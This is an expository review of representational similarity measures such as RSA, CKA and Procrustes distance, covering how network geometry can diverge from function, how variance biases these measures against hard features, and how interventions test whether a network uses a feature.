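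If a network only has to produce the correct output, its hidden geometry is almost arbitrary. In one study, researchers used a task in which the network learns where each item belongs in a hierarchy. They found a perfect solution whose hidden patterns formed the outline of an elephant. The resulting similarity matrix was highly structured but did not reflect the hierarchy at all.

The similarity matrix becomes unique under either of two further requirements. If a network solves the task perfectly with the smallest possible hidden responses and readout weights, its matrix reflects the hierarchy. If it instead does so with the smallest possible weights in both layers, its matrix reflects a mixture of the hierarchy and the similarities between the inputs. These two matrices generally differ, so two networks that compute the same function can have an imperfect RSA score when each meets a different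 requirement.

Braun and colleagues then moved networks at random among solutions that produced the same output. For networks without the extra requirements, RSA scores between networks fluctuated unpredictably, whether or not the networks computed the same function. Using linear regression to predict one network's hidden responses from another's was also unreliable. Its accuracy depended mainly on each network's kind of solution, and only slightly on whether the two computed the same function.

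Nonlinear networks can also do the same task with different hidden geometries. The researchers trained a ReLU network with 1,024 hidden units to recognise handwritten digits, then adjusted it until its hidden responses to 1,024 images looked like a picture of two elephants. The adjusted network still gave every training image the same label as before. This shows that such a solution is possible, though ordinary training would be very unlikely to produce it.

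### One image far from the rest

A much simpler change can also lower a similarity score. In *Reliability of CKA as a Similarity Measure in Deep Learning*, Davari, Horoi and colleagues (2022) calculate the linear CKA between a layer and a copy of it in which some images' response patterns have all moved the same distance in one direction.

If only one of n images moves, CKA approaches the following limit as the image gets further away:

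CKA → [1/(n − 1)] × (‖x‖² / average ‖x‖²) × √D

Here x is the moved image's original pattern after centring, the average is over all the images, and D is the effective number of dimensions the patterns spread over. With 10,000 images, a typical x and a D of 25, the limit is about 0.0005, even though 9,999 of the patterns are identical in the two copies. The score falls this far because high-variance directions dominate CKA, and almost all the variance in the altered copy is between the moved image and the rest.

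A rank-based RSA score is much less sensitive to this. With 100 images, moving one image changes 99 of the 4,950 distances. If those 99 become the largest distances, the Spearman correlation with the original RDM falls only to about 0.96, while a Pearson correlation would fall much further.

Moving a whole category can lower CKA too. In the toy layer, adding 10 to the colour unit's response to both round images doesn't affect a shape readout, which uses only the shape unit. A linear readout can still recover colour by using the shape unit to cancel the shift. Yet CKA between the original and shifted layers is 0.71. Davari and colleagues prove more generally that such a move can lower CKA even when the same boundary separates two groups of patterns with the same margin before and after it.

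Such shifts can occur in real networks. CKA heat maps often show a large block of similar late layers, and Davari and colleagues cite work that traced this pattern to a few images with unusually strong influence, which raised the scores. In their own experiments, they optimised networks to have high or low CKA values without substantially changing what the networks did.

Extra units can also change a network's geometry without changing its output. If a network has 100 copies of one unit, each with a hundredth of the original outgoing weight, the output is the same but the copied feature dominates the distances. In a layer with 100 independent features of equal strength, adding more and more copies of one feature's unit would lower CKA with the original layer towards 0.1. *Contravariance Theory* (2026) proves that for some pairs of networks with the same function, duplication alone can bring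 the score arbitrarily close to zero. Random activity that the task doesn't need can also lower the score. *Discovering alternative solutions beyond the simplicity bias in recurrent neural networks* (2025) derives an upper limit on the score when this noise is strong and high-dimensional. The limit is proportional to √(k/P), where k is the number of dimensions in the original responses and P is the number of inputs, so adding inputs lowers it.

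### Which measures track behaviour?

*Grounding Representation Similarity Through Statistical Testing* proposes that a good measure should change only when what the network does changes. CKA doesn't meet this requirement when a single distant image brings it close to zero. *The Geometry of Meaning in Neural Manifolds* (2026) tests an alternative measure on patterns that shift without becoming harder to separate. As the shift grew, CKA kept falling, while the alternative dropped at first and then stayed at about 0.78, still well below 1 even though the two sets of patterns were equally easy to classify.

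These are constructed cases, so they don't show how well the measures work on ordinary trained networks. Bo, Soni and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Evaluating Representational Similarity Measures from the Lens of Functional Correspondence*, using 19 vision models and 20 image data sets, including silhouettes, photographs in altered styles, faces and flowers. They trained a linear readout on each model's responses, mostly from its second-to-last layer, and compared the readouts' answers in ten ways, including whether two models got the same images wrong. They then tested whether models with similar representations also behaved alike.

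Linear CKA and Procrustes distance tracked behaviour best. Procrustes distance centres and rescales two sets of patterns, rotates or reflects one to fit the other as closely as possible, and measures the remaining mismatch. Linear predictivity, a standard measure in neuroscience, tracked behaviour only moderately well. CKA is therefore useful for comparing real networks, even though it is easy to manipulate. Ordinary training may rarely produce networks like Davari and colleagues' altered ones.

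The result has two limitations. First, the models included untrained copies of several networks. Untrained networks classify badly, so a measure that separates them from trained ones, as Procrustes distance clearly did, will tend to agree with behaviour even if it can't distinguish one good classifier from another. Second, the behaviour came from new linear readouts rather than the models' own outputs, so it reflects what such a readout can extract from a layer, which may differ from what the network uses.

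A little other evidence also favours measures that preserve overall geometry. The survey *Similarity of Neural Network Models* (2023) describes a study that deleted units from image classifiers and found that Procrustes distance and CKA tracked the effects better than measures based on canonical correlation. In another study, Procrustes distance generally did better than CKA. *Does Representation Similarity Capture Function Similarity?* also recommends testing measures by removing units, because a layer may contain information that the rest of the network doesn't use.

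The best measure may depend on the question. *ReSi* (2024), a benchmark for similarity measures, tests whether similar representations go with similar predictions, and whether a measure can recognise groups of models that differ by design, usually in their training. A measure can do better on one test than the other. In an example from Bo and colleagues, soft matching was the best at separating convolutional networks from transformers, while linear predictivity did not clearly separate networks by either architecture or training. *Comparing and Integrating Different Notions of Representational Correspondence in Neural Systems* (2025) finds that measures often give conflicting results because they preserve different things, such as geometry, the tuning of individual units, or what a linear readout can extract.

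### Similar to which readout?

Almudévar and Ortega (2026), in *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information*, define similarity by what a later stage can do with each representation. Usable information is the amount by which a representation improves the best predictions that a given family of readouts can make. For example, a layer might encode an object's colour in a form that a deeper network can use but a linear readout can't. The usable information about colour is then positive for the deeper network and zero for the linear readout.

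Researchers can compare two networks by stitching them together. They add a small layer that converts the first network's patterns into a form that the second network's later layers can use, then measure the accuracy of the combination. They repeat this in the other direction, because one network's patterns may contain all the information the other uses, plus information the other lacks. The ratio for each direction is the stitched accuracy divided by the receiving network's normal accuracy, and the similarity is the lower of the two ratios. If both networks normally score 80 per cent and the stitched versions score 76 and 60 per cent, the ratios are 0.95 and 0.75, so the similarity is 0.75.

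The two circle networks show that the answer depends on what the added layer can compute. A layer that can only rotate the patterns can't turn the tetrahedron into the square. A linear layer can't exactly convert one network's patterns into the other's for every arrow, because the two sets of tuning curves drop to zero at different directions. But a linear layer can recover the arrow's direction, and four rectified units can then compute the other network's responses from it, so the two networks are interchangeable if the added layer includes those units.

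Almudévar and Ortega also prove that if two representations contain the same information about the input, they are equally useful for every task with a definite answer for each input, provided the readouts are powerful enough. "The same information" here means that anything that can be learned about the input from either representation can also be learned from the other. This is true of the two circle networks, even though their RDMs differ. Two networks can also be equally good at a task without containing the same information. For example, they can recognise dogs equally well while discarding different details of the background.

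### Is a different geometry a real difference?

A defender of RSA can reply that it should distinguish these networks because they have different codes. At φ = 0°, each of the four arrows activates its own unit, while at φ = 45°, each activates a mixture of two. Pashakhanloo and Zavatone-Veth partly agree, writing that sensitivity to this difference may be "either a bug or a feature", depending on the scientific goal.

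The difference can also affect later learning. Suppose both circle networks have to learn a new task, telling the arrows at 0 and 180 degrees from those at 90 and 270 with a linear readout. At φ = 0°, weights of 1, −1, 1 and −1 on the four units solve it. At φ = 45°, no linear readout can, because each group occupies two opposite corners of a square and no straight line separates the groups. This difference is visible in the RDMs but not in the networks' performance on the original task. However, the new task breaks the symmetry by singling out four directions. If it used the arrows at 45, 135, 225 and 315 degrees instead, the network with φ = 45° would have the advantage.

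Geometry also matters because it affects how much noise changes the output. If the shape unit responds twice as strongly and its outgoing weight is half as large, fixed noise in the unit's response has half the effect on the output. But an error in the outgoing weight has twice the effect, because it multiplies a larger response. Braun and colleagues show that the expected damage from noise in the weights, suitably scaled, depends on the sum of the squared hidden responses and the squared readout weights. For a feature with a response of 1 and a readout weight of 1, the sum is 2. With a response of 2 and a weight of 0.5, the output is the same but the sum is 4.25.

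The solutions most robust to noise in the weights are therefore those with the smallest hidden responses and readout weights, which have a unique similarity matrix. Robustness to input noise and accuracy on new data don't single out one similarity matrix, because they depend only on the function the whole network computes. In tests with ReLU networks trained on handwritten digits, versions with rescaled units, duplicated units or useless extra units computed the same function as the originals but lost accuracy faster when noise affected the weights. The duplicated versions were the most robust of the three because noise in the copies partly averaged out.

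Braun and colleagues suggest that this could explain why separate systems often develop similar geometries. If brains and artificial networks both need to tolerate imprecise connections, or if training favours small weights, both could end up with geometries that reflect the task. A high RSA score might then reflect a shared need for robustness as well as a shared function. However, the proof covers only linear networks with one hidden layer, and the tests on ReLU networks compared only a few deliberate alterations. We don't yet know whether this explains the similarities between deep vision networks and the brain.

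A low similarity score therefore needs a follow-up test before a researcher concludes that two networks have learned different features. If a readout recovers the named feature equally well from both layers, the layers may differ only in how they arrange it. Experimenters have found that similarity matrices in cortex can change over time, and Pashakhanloo and Zavatone-Veth point out that this could likewise come from drift between equally good arrangements of the same feature.

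## Does the geometry show every feature the network uses?

Rescaling a unit's weights can shrink its contribution to the distances in an RDM without changing the network's output, so the RDM may barely reflect a feature that the network still needs. Yet RSA, PCA and many other methods treat the variance a feature contributes to the responses as a measure of its importance. *Representation biases* (Lampinen, Chan and colleagues, 2025) questions this assumption with experiments in which networks had to learn two features equally well.

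### A small response can still be useful

The toy layer has one unit for shape and one for colour. If the colour unit's responses shrink from 1 and −1 to 0.1 and −0.1, the squared distance is 4 between images that differ only in shape, 0.04 between images that differ only in colour, and 4.04 between images that differ in both. Colour then accounts for about 1 per cent of the variance. A model RDM for shape correlates almost perfectly with the layer's RDM. With many pictures of each kind, a model RDM for colour would correlate with the layer's RDM at about 0.01.

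A linear readout can still recover colour perfectly by giving the colour unit a weight of 10, which turns its responses back into 1 and −1. In a brain, noise might obscure such a small signal, so variance is a better guide there to what a readout could use. Most trained image classifiers have no such noise, so a response of 0.1 is as reliable as a response of 1.

Deleting the colour unit would therefore remove half of what the layer encodes, but linear CKA between the original and reduced layers would still be 0.99995. If shape has a variance of 1 and colour a variance of v, CKA is 1/√(1 + v²). Normalized Bures similarity, which is closely related to Procrustes distance, is more sensitive to the loss. It would be 1/√(1 + v), or 0.995.

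Cloos, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Differentiable Optimization of Similarity Scores Between Models and Brains*, show that artificial data can score as very similar to real recordings without encoding a feature as clearly. They adjusted random numbers to raise their similarity score with recordings from monkeys. In one data set, the monkeys attended to either the colour or the motion of a stimulus. The artificial data reached CKA scores near 1, but a decoder identified the attended property less accurately from them than from the real recordings.

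In *Grounding Representation Similarity with Statistical Testing*, Ding, Denain and Steinhardt (2021) deleted the principal components of a language model's last layer, starting with those of least variance. They had to delete 97 per cent of the components before CKA showed a bigger change than it shows between models trained from two random seeds. By then, a linear readout's accuracy at judging whether a sentence was positive or negative had dropped from 80 to 63 per cent, where guessing gives 50. By contrast, deleting only the largest component can lower CKA sharply. *Geometric Stability* (2026) reports a drop from 1 to 0.273 in artificial data with gradually declining variances.

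### When two properties give the same answer

A feature may also contribute little variance because the network hardly uses it. In *What shapes feature representations?*, Hermann and Lampinen (2020) made images that each showed one of ten shapes in one of ten textures and one of ten colours. They trained copies of AlexNet and ResNet-50 to classify one of these properties, then tested how accurately a linear readout could recover all three from the upper layers.

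Before training, colour was easiest to recover, followed by shape, then texture. Training a network to classify one property generally made that property easier to recover and the other two harder, though the readout still did better than chance on them.

In another version of the images, each shape always came in the same colour, so a network could classify them by either property. After training, the readout recovered colour almost perfectly from AlexNet but did much worse on shape. From some layers, it recovered shape less accurately than before training. When shape and texture predicted the same class, shape was easier to recover. A property can therefore predict the class perfectly and still have little influence on a layer's geometry, because the network has learned to use another property. These tests measured what a new readout could recover, so they don't directly show which property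 the network relied on.

Hermann and Lampinen also used RSA to compare networks, using images in which the three properties varied independently. Pairs of networks trained to classify shape had an average score of 0.624, and pairs of untrained networks scored 0.619. Pairs trained to classify texture, the hardest property, scored 0.408, so by this measure they were less alike than the untrained networks.

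### Two tasks learned perfectly

Testing whether variance tracks importance requires a network that has to use both features. Lampinen, Chan and Hermann (2024), in *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more*, gave a small network 32 inputs, each 0 or 1, and trained it to answer two questions through separate outputs. The easy question was whether one particular input was 1. The hard question was whether an odd number of four other inputs were 1, which requires knowing all four. The network learned to answer both questions perfectly on new examples.

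For each feature, they used a regression to predict every unit's response in the second-to-last layer from the correct answer to the corresponding question, then calculated the share of the layer's total variance that these predictions explained. The easy feature explained over 50 per cent and the hard one about 5 per cent, even though the network used both in the same way, as the input to a final yes-or-no classification. The share explained by the easy feature kept growing long after the network had learned it, especially while performance on the hard question was improving fastest.

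A two-dimensional map of this layer would be misleading. The first two principal components, which give the same map as classical MDS, showed two clusters that matched the easy feature, with both values of the hard feature mixed in each. When Lampinen and colleagues kept only those two components, the network answered the easy question perfectly but was at chance on the hard one. It needed at least four components to do better on the hard question. Training on more easy questions pushed the hard feature into even later components. A t-SNE map showed the hard feature somewhat better when there was one easy feature, but not when there were many.

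### What happens to RSA scores?

A rough calculation shows how this difference in variance affects similarity scores. Suppose a network trained on both tasks has 50 per cent of its variance along an easy direction, 5 per cent along a hard one, and 1 per cent along each of 45 others that no other network shares. Its linear CKA would be 0.5/√(0.5² + 0.05² + 45 × 0.01²), or about 0.99, with a network that encodes only the easy feature, and about 0.10 with a network that encodes only the hard feature.

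The trained networks followed this pattern. Networks trained on both tasks looked very similar to those trained only on the easy task and very different from those trained only on the hard one. A researcher could easily conclude from these scores that the two-task networks had not learned the hard task. Networks trained only on the hard task did not look especially similar to one another either.

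Lampinen and colleagues also compared networks that had each learned two features of varying difficulty. They found that two networks trained on the same pair of hard features could look less similar to each other than to a network that computed only easy features. They used Euclidean distance, which depends heavily on variance, but cosine distance gave similar results.

This also makes the noise ceiling harder to interpret, because the ceiling depends on how well subjects' data match one another. In Lampinen and colleagues' 2025 comparison, a network trained on several easy tasks matched networks trained on several hard tasks better than the hard-task networks matched one another, although its responses could not be used to solve the hard tasks. If the hard-task networks were human subjects, the easy-task network would appear to be an excellent model of them, and the features they used to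 solve the hard tasks would be part of what looked like noise or individual differences.

### Why does the easy feature take up more variance?

One cause is that a network usually learns simple features first, and features learned earlier tend to take up more variance. Training the network on the hard question before introducing the easy one reduced the gap but did not eliminate it.

Features that are rare in the training data also explained less variance. This is partly because a feature present in few examples contributes less variance even if it changes the network's response by the same amount. The low variance of a rare feature is therefore weaker evidence of a bias in learning than the gap in variance between equally common features.

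Another cause is that a network can compute a nonlinear feature in several ways that produce different geometries. Suppose two networks have to detect whether exactly one of two inputs is 1. The first has a unit that responds if at least one input is 1 and another that responds only if both are. The second has a unit that responds only if the first input alone is 1 and another that responds only if the second input alone is 1.

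| Inputs | First network | Second network |
|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | (0, 0) | (0, 0) |
| 0, 1 | (1, 0) | (0, 1) |
| 1, 0 | (1, 0) | (1, 0) |
| 1, 1 | (1, 1) | (0, 0) |

The first network gets the right answer by subtracting its second unit's response from its first, and the second network by adding its two units' responses. Four of the six squared distances between response patterns are 1 in both networks. In the first network, the squared distance is 2 between (0, 0) and (1, 1) and 0 between (0, 1) and (1, 0). In the second, these two values are swapped. The two RDMs therefore have a Pearson correlation of −1, even though the networks compute the same function. No later layer could convert either set of patterns into the other, because each network responds identically to two inputs that the other distinguishes.

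The figure of 5 per cent therefore leaves out some of the hard feature's influence. It counts only variance that follows the final answer, not other variance that the steps towards that answer may produce. Lampinen and colleagues repeated the analysis with a separate label for every combination of the relevant inputs, which captures any way of computing the hard feature from those inputs alone. A large gap remained when the network learned both features together, but the gap disappeared when it learned the hard feature first. Learning order and the variety of possible solutions together seem to explain most of the difference. But the correction requires knowing in advance which inputs matter and all their possible combinations, which is impractical for a network trained on photographs.

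### Do vision networks do the same?

Lampinen and colleagues also trained convolutional networks to classify an object's colour, shape and texture at once. Colour was the easiest property to learn and shape the hardest. In networks without skip connections, colour explained the most variance in the last layer before the classifier stage, but in ResNets shape did. Researchers therefore can't correct for the bias by assuming that the easiest feature always dominates. The difference may arise because recognising a shape requires combining information over a larger area, but the experiment doesn't establish this.

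In another test, the networks had to classify one of three objects and report whether the other two matched in colour, shape and texture. In both kinds of network, the simple properties explained more variance than the relations between objects. Colour and texture also explained more than shape in this test, even in ResNets. These differences had mostly disappeared by the second-to-last layer, so the tenfold gap in the small network is not a good estimate of the gap in a vision network.

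In *Understanding Visual Feature Reliance through the Lens of Complexity*, Fel, Béthune and colleagues (2024) studied a more realistic case, a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet. They used a non-negative factorization of its second-to-last layer to find 10,000 features, each a direction in the space of units. They rated a feature as simple if a linear readout could recover it from early layers, and complex if the readout could recover it only from layers near the end of the network. Simple features included the colours of sky and grass, while the most complex included whiskers and insect legs.

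Complex features tended to appear later in training, with a correlation of nearly 0.5 between complexity and how late a readout could recover them. By the end of training, they also tended to contribute less to the scores the network gave each category. Fel and colleagues suggest that many of these features, which they call "support features", matter little individually but together contribute substantially to performance.

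These results agree with the small experiments about the order of learning, but they do not show that complex features matter more than their variance suggests. Lampinen and colleagues designed their experiments so that the two features were equally important. In the ImageNet network, individual complex features may contribute less because the network really relies on them less. Fel and colleagues did not compare each feature's importance with its share of the variance, which would test the assumption most directly.

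### Computing on encrypted numbers

Lampinen and colleagues' 2025 paper uses homomorphic encryption to show how far a system's internal states can diverge from what it computes. Homomorphic encryption lets a computer do calculations on encrypted data without decrypting them first, and decrypting the result gives the right answer.

A much simpler scheme, which handles only addition, encrypts a digit by adding a secret random number and keeping only the last digit. With secret numbers 9 and 5, the digits 3 and 4 become 2 and 9. Adding these gives 11, which becomes 1. Decryption subtracts both secret numbers, which gives −13, then adds 10s until the result is no longer negative, which gives 7. If every encryption uses a new random number, two encrypted 3s are no more alike on average than an encrypted 3 and an encrypted 8. An RDM of the encrypted digits would therefore reveal nothing about the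 original numbers, even though the system adds them correctly. Fully homomorphic schemes can do any calculation that can be built from additions and multiplications.

The example proves that a system can use a feature systematically even when neither distances nor a linear readout reveal it, but not that trained networks do this. Engineers designed these schemes to hide information, and they are usually too slow for practical use. Lampinen and colleagues suggest that similar practical limits may push brains and networks towards simpler codes. The last step of an ordinary image classifier is also a linear readout, so the information that determines its answer must be linearly available in the layer before, even if it accounts for little of that layer's variance. It need not be linearly available in earlier layers.

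### The case for keeping variance

Lampinen and colleagues argue against abandoning RSA because high-variance features often do play a real part in what a network does. The network trained on both tasks resembled the one trained on the easy task because both computed the easy feature, so the similarity score correctly reflected a feature they shared. But the features that dominate the geometry shouldn't be treated as a complete list of those the network uses.

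Variance can also affect what a network learns next. In the 2024 study, new classifiers trained on an existing network's responses relied much more on the easy feature than the hard one when both predicted the label reliably and equally well.

A measure that ignored variance and gave every direction equal weight would have a different problem, because it would count directions that don't affect the network's answer as much as those that do. For example, a ResNet-50 has 2,048 units in its second-to-last layer and chooses among 1,000 categories. Its choice depends only on differences between category scores, and those depend on at most 999 directions in that layer. At least 1,049 directions therefore have no effect on the choice.

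The argument for variance is weaker when researchers interpret agreement between systems. Lampinen and colleagues suggest that simple or common features, which almost any training would produce, could partly explain why so many networks match visual cortex about equally well. High similarity scores are consistent with both this explanation and their more optimistic one, that brains and networks face the same constraints and so arrive at similar solutions.

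### Changing the responses and watching the output

An intervention tests more directly whether a network uses a feature. Suppose r is a response pattern and u is a direction of length 1 that carries the feature. Subtracting (r·u)u from r removes the pattern's component along u. The experimenter then passes the altered pattern through the rest of the network and checks whether the output changes. In the toy layer, removing the colour direction would barely affect the distances, but the colour readout would produce the same output for red and green images. Removing random directions of similar variance is a useful control, since any large enough disturbance can change the output.

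Another option is to push the responses towards a different value of the feature. Lampinen and colleagues did this in their small network by estimating the average difference in response between examples with and without a feature, then adding or subtracting multiples of that difference. They could flip every answer to the easy question without changing any answers to the hard one. They could also flip the hard answers without changing the easy ones, unless the change was extremely large. The hard feature needed a smaller change because it took up less variance. This is strong evidence that the network used both features, and that variance was a poor measure of how much the output depended on each.

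Tests of individual features in vision networks are less direct. Fel and colleagues studied the layer just before a linear readout, so they could calculate a feature's effect without deleting it. A feature's contribution to a category's score is its strength in the image multiplied by its effect per unit of strength, which is also how much the score would change if the feature were absent. The finding that complex features matter less individually is therefore based on something close to an intervention. But the measure gives the effect on a score, and a feature can raise a category's score considerably without changing which category comes first.

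Other interventions on vision networks address different questions. The deletion study in *Similarity of Neural Network Models* compared similarity measures and did not identify what the deleted units encoded. In Allakhverdov and colleagues' colour swap, a separate network produced the pictures, so the result doesn't show how the encoder's own task depends on colour. Removing the planted pixel gave clear evidence that the network relied on it, but Dujmović and colleagues already knew what to remove.

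Choosing what to remove is the main difficulty. Researchers usually find candidates with PCA, clustering or regression, all of which favour features with high variance. Factorizing the similarity matrix can help with weak dimensions, and a sparse autoencoder can search for thousands of features, but both are usually fitted to reproduce as much of their data as possible. An autoencoder that ignored colour in the toy layer would lose only 1 per cent of the variance. Researchers can confirm that a candidate matters by intervening on it, but they can't find a feature this way unless they think to test it.

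Networks may also reach the same answer in more than one way. Suppose a network labels a photograph "boat" if it detects either a hull or water. Removing the hull direction won't change the label for a boat at sea, even though the network needs that direction to recognise a boat in a dry dock. Adding a strong hull signal will always produce the label "boat", which could wrongly suggest that the network recognises boats only by their hulls. Testing both features, separately and together, on boats in varied settings would reveal both routes.

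Lampinen and colleagues recommend starting with a full description of what the system does, then looking for the responses behind each part of its behaviour. In their small network, this approach would quickly show that the easy feature could not explain the answers to the hard question. For a classifier's last hidden layer, the readout weights show which directions affect each category's score, regardless of their variance. Earlier layers are harder to analyse because the nonlinear steps after them can change which directions matter from image to image.

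Lampinen and colleagues discuss a method by Sexton and Love that replaces a network's responses with ones predicted from brain activity and tests whether the network still works. This is a stricter test than correlating two RDMs, because the brain data must contain the information the network's later layers need. But it cannot show whether the network has captured everything the brain uses. That would require replacing the brain's activity with the network's and measuring the effect on behaviour, which is usually not possible.
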